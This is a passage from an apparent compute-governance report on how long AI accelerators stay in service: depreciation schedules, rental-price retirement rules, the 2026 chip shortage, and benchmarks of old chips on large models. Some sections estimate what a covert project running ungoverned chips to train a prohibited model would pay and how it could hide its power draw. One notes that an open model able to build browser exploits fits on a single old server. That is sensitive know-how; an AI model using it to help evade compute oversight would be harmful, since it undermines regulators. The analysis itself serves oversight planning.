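Kshirsagar supposes that Microsoft spends $80 billion a year on AI infrastructure, half of it on computing hardware that lasts three years. Each year's hardware then costs about $13 billion a year to replace, but if Microsoft assumes a six-year life, it reports only about half of that as depreciation. Kshirsagar calls the difference a subsidy. It makes AI services look cheaper to provide than they are, so Microsoft can support low prices at its partner OpenAI while business customers are choosing a supplier. The reported costs catch up after three to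 six years, but by then customers have signed long contracts and built their systems around one provider. A rival with cheaper technology may not be able to win them back. He compares this to Google's dominance in search, which lasted even though users could switch with a few clicks.

Kshirsagar bases his estimate of such a short life partly on the anonymous Alphabet architect's claim about physical wear, which Delta's replacement records contradict. His more serious argument is that competition will make the H100 uneconomic while it still works, because Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell product, runs inference four to five times faster. That depends on whether customers can get enough of the new chips. He also said that he might be wrong and asked for corrections.

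Even if Kshirsagar is right about the chips' useful life, it isn't clear that accounting creates the advantage he describes. Microsoft pays for its chips up front, whatever useful life it assumes, and it knows its own replacement plans. Slow depreciation helps to fund low prices only if it misleads investors or lenders. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted by AFP, thought shorter lives would hurt Oracle and CoreWeave most, since both had borrowed heavily, and he wasn't worried about Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If Luria is right, the companies that Kshirsagar expects to benefit are the ones that least need slow depreciation to raise their reported profits.

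After the telecom crash of the early 2000s, new companies could buy optical fiber cheaply and use it for decades. Kshirsagar doubts that this would work with AI chips, because a company running three-year-old chips would be competing against rivals with the latest ones. This is reasonable for a company that has to match its rivals' prices. But someone who buys ungoverned chips to train a prohibited model doesn't have to match anyone's prices, so a crash that floods the market with cheap three-year-old chips would help that buyer.

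### What outsiders can learn about a fleet

In November 2026, Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia Business School, tried to find out how much an outsider can learn by estimating Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data. He published his assumptions in a spreadsheet. He chose Meta because it has said more than its rivals about how many chips it has. It also doesn't rent computing power to other companies, which makes its accounts easier to read.

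He concludes that neither side's evidence settles the question. The fact that old chips still work doesn't prove that the depreciation schedules are right, because a working chip can be nearly worthless. The fact that a company replaces its chips quickly doesn't prove that the old ones lost their value either. Whether the investment pays off is a separate question, because a company can depreciate a chip sensibly and still earn too little from it.

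Part of the confusion is that people mean different things by a chip's value. One measure is its price on the used market, but few used AI chips are sold, and shortages and gluts move the price a lot. Another is the cost of buying the same computing capability new, which is falling fast, so an old chip's book value may be well above it. The measure that matters for deciding whether to keep a chip running is its "value in use", Rajgopal's term for what the chip will earn inside the company's own business.

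Outsiders can't see a chip's value in use. Meta's chips help choose which ads people see, but they work with Meta's software, data and engineers, so it is hard to say how much of the income comes from any one chip. The problem would be worse with an ungoverned generation, because no accounts or market prices would show what freedom from the rules was worth to its owner.

The size of a fleet is also weak evidence of how long its chips stay in use. Suppose a company doubles its purchases every year and buys 800,000 chips in the latest year, after 400,000 the year before, 200,000 the year before that, and so on. It has 1.4 million chips if it retires them after three years and 1.575 million if it retires them after six. Doubling the time in service makes the fleet only 12.5 percent bigger, and an outside estimate of purchases could easily be off by more than that.

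To get around this, an outsider would need to know how many chips of each model the company installed each year and how many it has since removed. The annual reports don't include these numbers. Amazon reports a single figure for servers and networking equipment, and Microsoft's figure also includes software.

### Using the schedules to plan governance

These broad categories also make depreciation schedules less reliable for predicting how long an accelerator generation will last. A six-year estimate for "servers" covers ordinary processors and storage as well as AI accelerators. Most of the extensions were made before accelerators took up so much of the companies' budgets, so they probably reflect experience with ordinary servers. Amazon's five-year figure may be closer to what a large operator expects from AI hardware, but Amazon hasn't said so.

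The useful life also ends when a company sells a chip, even if the buyer runs it for years. Amazon's cut could mean some of its chips reach the second-hand market a year earlier. They would still work just as well, but inspectors might find their new owners harder to trace than Amazon.

A chip can also stay with its first owner after its book value reaches zero. Amazon (2026) says in the notes to its accounts that its equipment totals include fully depreciated assets, but it does not say how many of them are servers.

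A whole generation takes longer to depreciate than a single chip, because depreciation starts when a machine goes into service and companies go on installing the same generation for years. If a company installs a generation over three years and assumes a six-year life, the last machines reach zero book value nine years after the first ones went into service. Some equipment also waits a long time to be installed. Companies don't depreciate construction in progress until the assets are ready to use, and Amazon had $71.7 billion of it at the end of 2025, though that figure includes unfinished buildings.

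Five to six years is therefore a reasonable low estimate of how long large commercial owners will keep an accelerator. It is consistent with cloud companies withdrawing their older GPU models after seven to nine years. It isn't an upper limit, especially for an owner who wants the chips because they are ungoverned.

Regulators could learn more from early-retirement charges like Amazon's. If several large operators reported big losses on the same generation at about the same time, that would suggest its chips were leaving their data centers. Regulators would then need to find out quickly whether the companies were destroying the chips or selling them.

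## When does it stop paying to run an old accelerator?

Rental prices show how much an old chip earns, which depreciation schedules don't. Cloud companies rent out GPUs by the hour, and the rate for an old model is what customers will pay for it when better ones exist. An owner deciding whether to keep the chip running compares that rent with the cost of running it. The purchase price doesn't matter, because switching the chip off won't recover it.

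The comparison works differently depending on whether the data center has power to spare.

### With power to spare

If an owner has more electricity and floor space than chips to fill them, an old chip isn't in the way of anything. It is worth running as long as

*r* > *c*

where *r* is the rent for an hour of the chip's time and *c* is the cost of running it for that hour, including electricity, cooling, space and repairs.

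In 2026, six years after its launch, the A100 still brought in about two and a half times its running cost, even at the lowest rent. Zeoli reports that it rented for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and cost about $0.40 an hour to run. About $0.05 of that cost was electricity, and the rest was colocation, the fee for space in someone else's data center.

Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020, so the rent has fallen by about 18 percent a year. If that continues, it will reach the running cost of $0.40 between 2031 and 2033, when the oldest A100s will be 11 to 13 years old. Those dates are slightly too late, because an owner pays for colocation even when nobody is renting the chip. If customers rent it 70 percent of the time, the running cost is about $0.56 per rented hour, and the rent stops covering it nearly two years sooner.

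Owners also have few alternatives to renting an old chip out again. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that operators rarely dismantle an installed rack of servers, and that loan agreements restrict CoreWeave and two similar companies from selling their GPU servers. When a customer's contract ends, the operator can find another customer or switch the rack off, and renting it out is better as long as the rent exceeds the running cost.

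### When power is scarce

In a data center with no spare power, an old chip uses electricity that a newer one could use. Covering its own running cost is then not enough. The owner should keep the old chip only while

(*r*₁ − *c*₁) / *k*₁ > (*r*₂ − *c*₂ − *p*) / *k*₂

The number 1 marks the old chip and 2 the new one. As before, *r* is the hourly rent and *c* the hourly running cost. *k* is the number of kilowatts the chip needs, including its share of the server's power, and *p* is the hourly amount that would pay off the new chip, with interest, over its planned life. The old chip has no *p* because its owner has already paid for it.

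An H100 and a B200 make a good test. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives late-November rents of $2.95 an hour for the H100 and $9.52 for the B200. Nvidia's eight-GPU servers draw up to about 10.2 kilowatts with H100s and 14.3 with B200s, or 1.28 and 1.79 kilowatts per chip. Zeoli uses a running cost of $0.40 an hour for the H100 as well. At the same cost per kilowatt, the B200 would cost $0.56 an hour to run.

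The price of a B200 is harder to determine. According to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese market report from early December, cloud companies recover the cost of their chips in about nine months, and a B200 rents for $8.92 an hour. That implies a cost of roughly $60,000 per chip if customers rent it around the clock. Paying that off over five years at 10 percent interest, with the chip rented 70 percent of the time, takes about $2.58 per rented hour.

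The two sides are then

H100: (2.95 − 0.40) / 1.28 ≈ $2.00 per kilowatt

B200: (9.52 − 0.56 − 2.58) / 1.79 ≈ $3.56 per kilowatt

for each rented hour. At these rents, an owner who is short of power and can get B200s should replace the H100s. A100s should go even sooner. At the $1.38 an hour that one marketplace listed in October, according to Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, an A100 earns about $1.20 per kilowatt after running costs.

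But the calculation assumes that the B200 will earn $9.52 an hour for five years, which is unlikely. If both chips' rents fall in proportion, the B200 is the better choice only when rents over the five years average more than about 48 percent of their late-November level. Below that, its extra earnings would not cover its purchase price, and the owner should keep the H100.

Long contracts suggest that the average could well be that low. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in October that a gigawatt of AI data center brings in $40 billion a year, or $40 million per megawatt. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that contracts lasting three to six months pay about that much, but that five-year contracts pay only $9.7 million to $18.7 million, or 24 to 47 percent of the short-term price. Some of those five-year contracts may have been signed before rents rose, so they may understate what an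 owner could get now. Paid-off H100s bring in about $14 million per megawatt a year at $2.95 an hour and 70 percent use.

An operator with poor credit should keep its old chips longer than a rich one, even if their data centers are identical, because borrowing costs it more. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that most of CoreWeave's debt carries 7 percent interest, while buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15 to 16 percent. At 7 percent, replacing the H100 pays if rents average more than 44 percent of the current level, but at 15 percent they have to average more than 54 percent.

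The rents also show that customers don't value chips by their best-case speed. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, says that on frontier workloads Blackwell chips can produce 30 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per second as Hopper chips did a year earlier. Yet customers pay a third as much to rent an H100 as to rent a B200, so many of them must have work for which the gap is much smaller, or be unable to get the newer chip.

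Under this rule, models within a generation can retire at different times because their rents can differ widely. The H200 uses the H100's processor with more, faster memory, and EconoTimes put its rent at $6.88. At that price, it earns more per kilowatt than a new B200 does after subtracting the B200's purchase cost. The figure may not be reliable, since it had jumped almost 15 percent in a week and Mills lists one version of the H200 at only $3.62 in October. Still, H200s will probably stay in service longer than H100s, and a stolen Hopper key would cover both.

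### H100 rents since 2023

Rental prices have changed a lot in three years, so a rule based on one month's prices can soon be out of date. The table gives reported hourly prices for an H100.

| Date | Rent | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Over $8 | Peak market price |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Market index |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Market index |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
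| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| September 2026 | $2.75 | Market index |
| November 2026 | $2.95 | Implied rental price |

These prices come from different series. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes the index in the table as a weighted average of prices from cloud companies and marketplaces, combined with surveys of contract prices. One-year contracts are usually cheaper than renting by the hour. Advertised prices are higher than what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a median advertised price of $3.53, compared with $2.74 for transactions in the same week.

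It is safest to compare prices of the same type. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose 38 percent in five months, from $1.70 to $2.35. The market index was still lower in September 2026 than in early 2025. So the H100 recovered part of its losses but remained far below its 2023 price.

Early rental income paid for many of the chips. Zeoli gives the example of an H100 that cost $40,000 in late 2023, including its share of the server, network and storage, and that customers rented 70 percent of the time at market rates. After running costs, it earned $32,500 in its first year and $17,800 in its second, so it paid for itself in less than two years, before interest. At $2.35 an hour it would earn about $12,000 a year from then on, so its owner has no financial reason to turn it off unless something better needs the power.

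### Kshirsagar's argument about resale

In December 2025, close to the bottom of the market, Kshirsagar argued that demand for old chips was too weak to justify the cloud companies' accounts. He was answering Nvidia, which had pointed to the secondary market, where buyers use older chips for less demanding work. His reply, *AI Chip Lifespans*, published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), lists three things that would have to be true for Nvidia to be right.

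Reselling old chips would need enough buyers. Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data-center products a year, and Kshirsagar thought the market for used chips was only a fraction of that. Buyers also need power, cooling and expertise, so the companies able to buy old chips are mostly the ones trying to get rid of them.

New chips would also have to arrive slowly enough for the market to absorb the old ones. Kshirsagar compared Nvidia to Tesla, whose price cuts on new cars made used ones lose 25 to 30 percent of their value a year. Each new Nvidia generation offered more computing for the money, which has a similar effect on older chips even though Nvidia wasn't cutting prices. He said the problem would be worse where power is scarce.

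Finally, strong demand for old chips should keep their rental prices high. Kshirsagar cited prices of $2.10 an hour for the H100 and $1.35 for the A100, from Silicon Data, which tracks GPU prices. He said these prices had collapsed to operating costs plus a small margin.

That last claim looks wrong even for December 2025. If Zeoli's $0.40 is about right, the A100 was earning more than three times its running cost and the H100 more than five times. Kshirsagar didn't give a figure for operating costs, and he may have been thinking of a company still paying off its chips. That debt would be a problem for the company, but it wouldn't be a reason to switch the chips off.

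In his more modest main conclusion, Kshirsagar accepted that old chips would find buyers but doubted that the prices would support an accounting life of five or six years. A $40,000 H100 must rent for about $1.49 an hour to cover six-year straight-line depreciation, or about $1.90 with 10 percent interest. The October 2025 low of $1.70 falls between the two, so he had reason to worry about companies that had borrowed to buy their chips. At his own figure of $2.10, though, the H100 was covering its costs, including interest.

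### What the 2026 shortage changed

Rents then rose, mainly because the industry couldn't make enough new chips. Power had been the most common limit on AI data centers in 2024 and 2025, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), but by May 2026 the tightest limit was chip production.

The shortage had two main causes. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips, was running its busiest production lines at or above planned capacity. Memory was also scarce. AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, which uses three to four times as much manufacturing capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. TSMC and the big memory makers had invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, and a new factory takes years to build.

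Owners short of power couldn't replace their H100s with B200s because nobody could deliver the B200s, however much more they would have earned per kilowatt. An old chip was therefore worth running as long as its rent exceeded its running cost, which it comfortably did.

Several things happened that Kshirsagar's argument would not have led anyone to expect:

- CoreWeave signed a contract in August 2026 to rent out A100s until 2029, according to Zeoli. The oldest A100s will then be nine years old.
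- SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU by early 2026, and that customers who had some were holding on to it.
- A company in China that bought an H200 system for 2.45 million yuan in February 2025 could value it at 3 million yuan after more than a year of use, TrendForce reported.
- Customers were renewing long leases on Hopper chips at up to twice the original price, according to Nvidia's Colette Kress, whose November earnings call 王 and 谭 (2026), in *直击英伟达财报电话会，Token降价、旧芯片涨租*, describe.

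The CoreWeave contract is the strongest evidence here, because a customer has committed to pay for chips that are already six years old. The H200 valuation is weaker because it comes from a country where US export controls make Nvidia chips unusually scarce. Kress's figure is a maximum, and Nvidia benefits from the impression that its chips hold their value, so the typical renewal price probably rose much less.

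CNAS also reports that Meta extended the planned lives of some of its older data centers because it couldn't buy new servers fast enough. The cause was a shortage of ordinary memory, so this may be better evidence about Meta's general-purpose servers than about its accelerators.

*What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025), published in the same month as Kshirsagar's article, reported a prediction by the research firm Alpine Macro that old chips would stay in demand for inference, since a company can often use more old chips in place of fewer new ones. Alpine Macro also said that software had made the A100 two to three times faster than at launch. It expected strong demand from China, including through the black market.

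One good year for old chips doesn't show that demand will keep up with supply. NVIDIA reported in November 2026 that its data-center sales had reached $107.6 billion in a single quarter, almost as much as the yearly total that Kshirsagar thought the used market couldn't absorb. The chips behind those sales will come off their first contracts around the end of the decade, and there will be several times as many of them as there are old chips today.

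### When his argument would hold again

Kshirsagar's argument holds only if new chips are plentiful and power is scarce. If new chips were scarce, owners would have nothing to replace their old ones with. If chips and power were both plentiful, owners could install the new chips and keep the old ones running. Rents would fall, but an H100's rent would have to drop 86 percent from its November level before it no longer covered a running cost of $0.40.

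Old chips would be most likely to be retired if companies had already bought more new chips than they could plug in. The 中财网 report mentions this as a risk. The money for the new chips would already be spent, as it is for the old ones, so *p* would drop out of the comparison. At November rents, a B200 would earn about $5.00 per kilowatt against $2.00 for the H100, and its owner would gain by swapping even if all rents fell by half.

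If rents fell without such a stockpile, owners of old chips would earn less, but new chips would also be harder to pay for, so many owners would keep what they had. The slump would speed up retirement only if the price of new chips fell too, perhaps because bankrupt companies were selling them off.

Some signs of oversupply appeared in late 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* quoted brokers who said AI startups were quietly trying to offload capacity. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), SpaceX cut its Blackwell rents from $15.50 an hour to about $11, and Anthropic had handed back chips. Tighter US controls on Chinese companies' use of data centers in Southeast Asia could free up more capacity.

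Customers may also be becoming less willing to spend more. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that AI use had surged but spending had slowed sharply because token prices had plunged. The companies that used AI most were slowing their spending the fastest. If AI companies earn less from each token while paying more for GPUs, they will eventually stop bidding up rents.

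The price indexes had not yet started to fall. Even after its price cut, SpaceX charged slightly more than EconoTimes' figure of $10.85 for a B300, so the cut may only have brought a high price closer to the market rate. In early December, 中财网 described rents as stable after a small one-off drop in the on-demand market.

B200 rents rose 28 percent between May and November on the spot market, but only 14 percent on two-year contracts, according to the Silicon Data figures in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Customers seem to have thought that part of the increase wouldn't last. B200 rents also rose faster than H100 and A100 rents. When rents rise this way, old chips become more profitable to run, but new chips' lead in earnings per kilowatt grows, so more owners will want to replace their old chips once they can get new ones.

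The shortage may last long enough to affect a whole generation of accelerators. CNAS quotes the head of TSMC as saying in April 2026 that supply wouldn't meet demand until 2027, and the head of the memory maker SK Hynix as saying the memory shortage could continue until 2030. But memory makers have a history of building too much after a shortage, so this one could also end in a glut.

### Owners who don't need a profit

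A state or a covert project would instead keep running old chips as long as the work they do, such as training a prohibited model, is worth more to it than the electricity, space and repairs.

The extra electricity that old chips use is a small expense. Suppose a project runs 10,000 H100s at full power all year. With 30 percent added for cooling, they need about 17 megawatts, which costs $11.6 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. About 4,400 B200s would match their peak speed and need about 10 megawatts, which would cost $7.2 million. Keeping the H100s therefore costs the project an extra $4.4 million a year in power.

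The B200s would cost about $264 million at the $60,000 price used above, so the power savings would take 60 years to pay for them. Peak speed may understate the B200's advantage, but even if the new chips used no electricity, they would save only $11.6 million a year, which would take about 23 years to cover their cost.

A100s are less efficient, but the result is similar. Powering ten thousand of them would cost about $7.4 million a year, $5.1 million more than powering B200s with the same total peak speed. Buying those B200s would cost about $83 million, or 16 years of the power savings.

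An owner cut off from legal suppliers would probably have to pay more than the market price for new chips. IntuitionLabs, citing press reports, says the price of export-restricted Nvidia chips on China's black market more than doubled. High black-market prices would also make ungoverned chips more valuable to anyone who already had them.

For a covert project, the amount of power it uses may be a bigger problem than the electricity bill, because a 17-megawatt site is harder to hide than a 10-megawatt one. The project could run its chips more slowly or divide them among several buildings, but either would make a large training run take longer.

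The largest cost of keeping the chips is the rent the owner gives up. At November prices and 70 percent use, 10,000 H100s could earn about $156 million a year after running costs, 35 times the extra power bill. A government might ignore this, but a company secretly using its own chips would have to explain why they weren't bringing in money. If rents fell, old chips would be cheaper for a covert project to keep.

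## How well do old accelerators run current AI models?

An owner who runs old chips at a loss can most easily use them for inference on an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, because the owner can download it instead of training one. Old chips can hold even the largest of these models, but they run them slowly. On long jobs that need quick responses, one new accelerator may do the work of dozens of old ones.

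### What limits inference

When a request arrives, the chips first process the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and then produce the answer one token at a time, a stage called decode. Prefill handles thousands of tokens at once, so arithmetic speed is the limit. In decode, each token depends on the one before, so the chips have to read the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) from memory again at every step. The limit is then usually memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chips can read that memory.

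Memory size limits how large a model and KV cache the chips can hold. The KV cache stores intermediate results for everything the model has read so far, so the model doesn't have to reread the conversation at every step. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a SemiAnalysis test in which eight B300s cached about 43 million tokens and eight B200s only 22 million. The B300 has just 50 percent more memory, but the parameters take up the same space on both, which leaves the B300s far more room for the cache.

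A chip's arithmetic speed generally doubles each time the precision of the numbers halves, according to Baseten, a company that runs inference for others. Nvidia's data-center GPUs gained 8-bit floating-point arithmetic with the H100 and 4-bit with Blackwell. An A100 can store a 4-bit model, but it has to convert the parameters to a format it supports, usually 16-bit, before multiplying, so it saves memory and bandwidth without getting the faster arithmetic.

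The last limit is how many chips share fast links. A large model has to be spread over several GPUs, which exchange results at every step. A100 and H100 servers usually link eight GPUs, and anything larger depends on a slower network between servers. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 links 72 GPUs in one rack. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites a SemiAnalysis test in which a B200 running DeepSeek R1 produced 941 tokens per second in an eight-GPU server and 4,130 in a 72-GPU rack.

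The table compares four Nvidia chips. The arithmetic speeds are peak rates, in trillions of operations per second, for the lowest-precision floating-point format each chip supports.

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Peak arithmetic speed | GPUs on fast links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 312 (16-bit) | 8 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 1,979 (8-bit) | 8 |
| B300 | about 270 GB | 8 TB/s | about 14,000 (4-bit) | 8 or 72 |
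| Rubin | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 50,000 (4-bit) | 72 |

A B300 has a bit over three times the A100's memory and four times its bandwidth, but about 45 times its peak arithmetic speed. An old chip therefore falls furthest behind when the work is mostly arithmetic and the model works acceptably with 4-bit numbers.

### Fitting a large model on old chips

The number of chips needed just to hold a model is

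*N* = *P* × *b* / (8 × *M*)

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *b* is the number of bits used to store each one, and *M* is the memory per chip in gigabytes. The A100 and H100 need the same number because both have 80 GB in their most common versions. (Some early A100s had 40 GB, and would need twice as many.)

| Model | Parameters | A100s or H100s at 4 bits | At 8 bits | At 16 bits | B300s at 4 bits |
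|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| GLM 5.3 | 744 billion | 5 | 10 | 19 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 10 | 20 | 40 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 18 | 35 | 70 | 6 |

These figures are minimums, since the KV cache also needs memory. In practice, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 4 bits would take two eight-GPU servers of A100s or H100s, and Kimi K3 would take three. Storing parameters at lower precision than the developer intended can make a model's answers worse, so the 4-bit column is most reliable for models released in that format.

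Quilici and colleagues think Kimi K3 is in the same size range as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of those models, but if the estimate is right, someone who stole one of them could also fit it on a few old servers.

GLM 5.3 is probably the more worrying model. In a controlled test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, it built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human input. At 4-bit precision, it fits on a single server of A100s, with more than 260 GB left for its cache. One server from an ungoverned generation could therefore be enough to pass the capability test, at least for cyberattacks.

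### How fast they would run it

Fitting a model doesn't make it fast. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses only 49 billion of its parameters for any one token, but different tokens use different ones, so a busy system has to read nearly all of them at each step. If the chips do nothing but read parameters, the most tokens per second that each user can get is

*v* = *N* × *B* / *S*

where *N* is the number of chips, *B* is the bandwidth of each one and *S* is the size of the stored model. At 4 bits, *S* is 0.8 TB. Sixteen A100s could then give each user at most 40 tokens per second, and sixteen H100s could give 67. The ceiling for a rack of 72 GB300s is 720.

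Real speeds are lower because the chips also have to read caches and exchange results. Speculative decoding raises speeds by having a small model guess several tokens ahead and the large model check those guesses in a single pass.

Long prompts are more of a problem for old chips. Processing 100,000 new tokens with this model takes about 10^16 operations, at two operations per active parameter per token. If the chips sustain 40 percent of their peak speed, this takes about 5 seconds on sixteen A100s, 0.8 seconds on sixteen H100s and 0.2 seconds on eight B300s. The true times would be longer, because this estimate leaves out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones. A five-second wait is tolerable for one user, but a system with a hundred users has to process many such prompts while also generating everyone's answers.

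A model generating 20 or 30 tokens per second is still faster than most people can read, but the delay accumulates when an AI agent takes hundreds of steps to finish a task.

### What the 2026 benchmarks found

Three groups published comparisons of chip generations in 2026, all concerned with agents. Their headline numbers differ partly because they divide by different things.

AgentX, from SemiAnalysis, replays recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The replay keeps the length and timing of each request but replaces the text, according to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, and a valid run lasts at least 15 minutes. The sessions are long, and the median request for DeepSeek V4 Pro had 88,000 input tokens and only 413 output tokens. The relevant results here are per dollar of the full cost of owning and running the hardware.

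On this measure the B300, using 4-bit arithmetic, did 12 times as well as the H100. But that result is for one model, the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the H200 was competitive with the B200 per dollar when few sessions ran at once and both used the same serving software. The H200 fell behind as the load grew because it ran out of memory for caches and had to move them to the server's slower main memory.

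Epoch AI found that GB300s sold in late 2025 offered only 2.3 times as much raw computing performance per dollar as the H100 and H200. Most of the 12-fold gap must therefore come from factors other than raw computing performance.

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) measures how many agents a system can serve per megawatt. The benchmark replays coding sessions of up to 200 turns and adds agents until the system misses a target for speed or the delay before the first token. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the easiest target is 20 tokens per second with the first token within 10 seconds, and the hardest is 180 tokens per second with the first token within 3 seconds. The power figure covers only the GPUs and their memory, not cooling or the rest of the server.

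Nvidia said these results showed a GB300 rack serving up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as Hopper. Nvidia tuned the GB300 setup itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the Hopper system, an H200, and warned that it might have more room to improve. But an H100 would probably have done worse than the H200 because it has less memory.

A GB300 can draw about twice as much power as an H200, so a 20-fold advantage per megawatt could mean a 40-fold advantage per chip. Its peak 8-bit speed is only about 2.5 times that of an H100 or H200. Counting chips in H100-equivalents based on peak speed could therefore overstate what a Hopper fleet can do, relative to GB300s, by a factor of 16 in the most demanding agent work.

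Epoch AI built its Inference Performance Index because inference performance can improve much more than FLOP/s suggests, Bogaart and colleagues explain. The index adds memory and communication between chips to the usual comparison by FLOP/s, according to Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) notes that the unit is the GB300, so an older chip counts as a fraction of a GB300. Measured by the index, world capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit computation grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026).

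The Rubin results so far come mainly from Nvidia. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that on AgentX with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Rubin rack processed up to 30 times as much per megawatt as a GB300 rack, which processed up to 15 times as much as Hopper. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the Rubin result when Nvidia published it in August. Multiplying the two figures does not reliably give Rubin's advantage over Hopper, because each is a maximum and the two maximums may occur at different speeds.

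### Why the gap is sometimes 100-fold and sometimes small

An "up to" figure gives only the largest advantage of a new system over an old one, and that ratio varies widely with the speed customers require. Suppose the old system can generate at most 67 tokens per second for each user. If customers require 60, it can serve only a few of them, so a new system that serves thousands looks hundreds of times better. If they require 70, the old system can't serve anyone and the ratio is infinite. If they require only 20, it can serve many users and the ratio is much smaller.

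This is how *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) could find a GB300 rack performing up to 65 times as well as a strong H100 setup with 8-bit arithmetic, and up to 100 times as well with 4-bit. The same tradeoff between speed and volume applies to new hardware. Nexithon Technologies reports that a Rubin system handling 1,536 requests at once produced 48,929 tokens per second in total, but only 32 per user. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens per second, and the total fell to 804.

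Long contexts widen the gap between old and new chips. They add prefill work, where the newest chips have their biggest advantage, and they fill memory with caches, so an old server can handle fewer users at once.

The gap between old and new accelerators is narrower for small models. A model with 27 billion parameters takes 27 GB at 8 bits per parameter, so it fits on one A100 with plenty of room and doesn't need fast links between chips. Memory bandwidth then limits the speed for a single user, and a B300 is about four times as fast as an A100. Small models are also getting better. Quilici and colleagues remark that Qwen3.8 27B easily beats Nemotron 3 Ultra, a far larger model from Nvidia.

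Batch work, such as summarizing a million short documents overnight, also helps old chips. Nobody is waiting for an answer, so the operator can process many requests together and use the arithmetic units fully. The gap between old and new chips should then come closer to the ratio of their peak speeds, which for a B300 over an H100 is a little over two at 8 bits and about seven if the B300 can use 4-bit arithmetic. But the contexts have to be short, because long ones take up memory and a later deadline doesn't add any. The H200 had trouble with DeepSeek V4 Pro when handling many long sessions at once.

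Some of the gap is also due to neglected software. Hopper ran Kimi K3 poorly in AgentX partly because the model is so large, and partly because neither Nvidia nor the maintainers of vLLM, an open-source program for running models, had focused on tuning it for Hopper. Tuning can make a large difference. Wing VC describes an AMD chip whose output on Qwen3.5 rose from 192 tokens per second to 3,660 in three months after three changes to an open-source program. That chip was new and its software had been bad, so owners of old Nvidia chips shouldn't expect a 19-fold gain, but they might get a useful one if they hired good engineers.

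DeepSeek is the best example of a company with a strong reason to do this. In March 2025 it published figures for one day of serving its 671-billion-parameter V3 and R1 models on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for China. An average of 227 eight-GPU servers produced 168 billion output tokens, at 20 to 22 tokens per second for each user. DeepSeek was advertising its efficiency, but it also released much of the software.

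At that rate, the hidden cluster of 20,000 H100s from the first section would produce about 1.9 trillion tokens a day, though far fewer with long agent sessions or a bigger model. Even a tenth of that total would be a large amount of AI work for a covert group.

### What the old chips are doing now

Operators have confirmed that their old accelerators are busy but have said little about what they run. In 2025, Alphabet described its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs as fully used. Those chips must date from 2017 or 2018, when Google's TPUs had 16 or 32 GB of memory each, so holding DeepSeek V4 Pro at 4 bits would take at least 25 of them. Google seems more likely to use them for its many smaller models.

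Kress made a similar claim about Nvidia's A100s on an earnings call in November 2025, the same month as Burry's accusation, and credited CUDA with keeping the chips useful. Nvidia wanted investors to believe that its customers' accounts were sound, and wanted customers to prefer its GPUs to rival chips with less established software. Google also had an interest, because it rents TPUs to other companies.

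A fully utilized chip can also do little work. Utilization usually means the share of time a chip is busy, so an A100 that takes a minute to finish one job is just as busy as a B300 that finishes ten such jobs in the same minute. CoreWeave's contract to rent out A100s until 2029 is better evidence that the work they do has some value.

Quilici and colleagues write that agentic work now dominates production inference traffic. If that continues, a growing share of commercial demand will be for the kind of work old chips do worst, leaving them with small models, short requests and jobs that can wait. This may not matter to an owner who wants ungoverned chips for a particular task, as long as the task is one of these or speed isn't important.

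### Serving one model with old and new chips

Operators can use old and new accelerators together by giving prefill and decode to the chips that suit each stage. Prefill depends mainly on arithmetic speed, and decode on memory bandwidth. An A100 has about a third of the H100's 16-bit arithmetic speed but 60 percent of its memory bandwidth, so it is at less of a disadvantage in decode.

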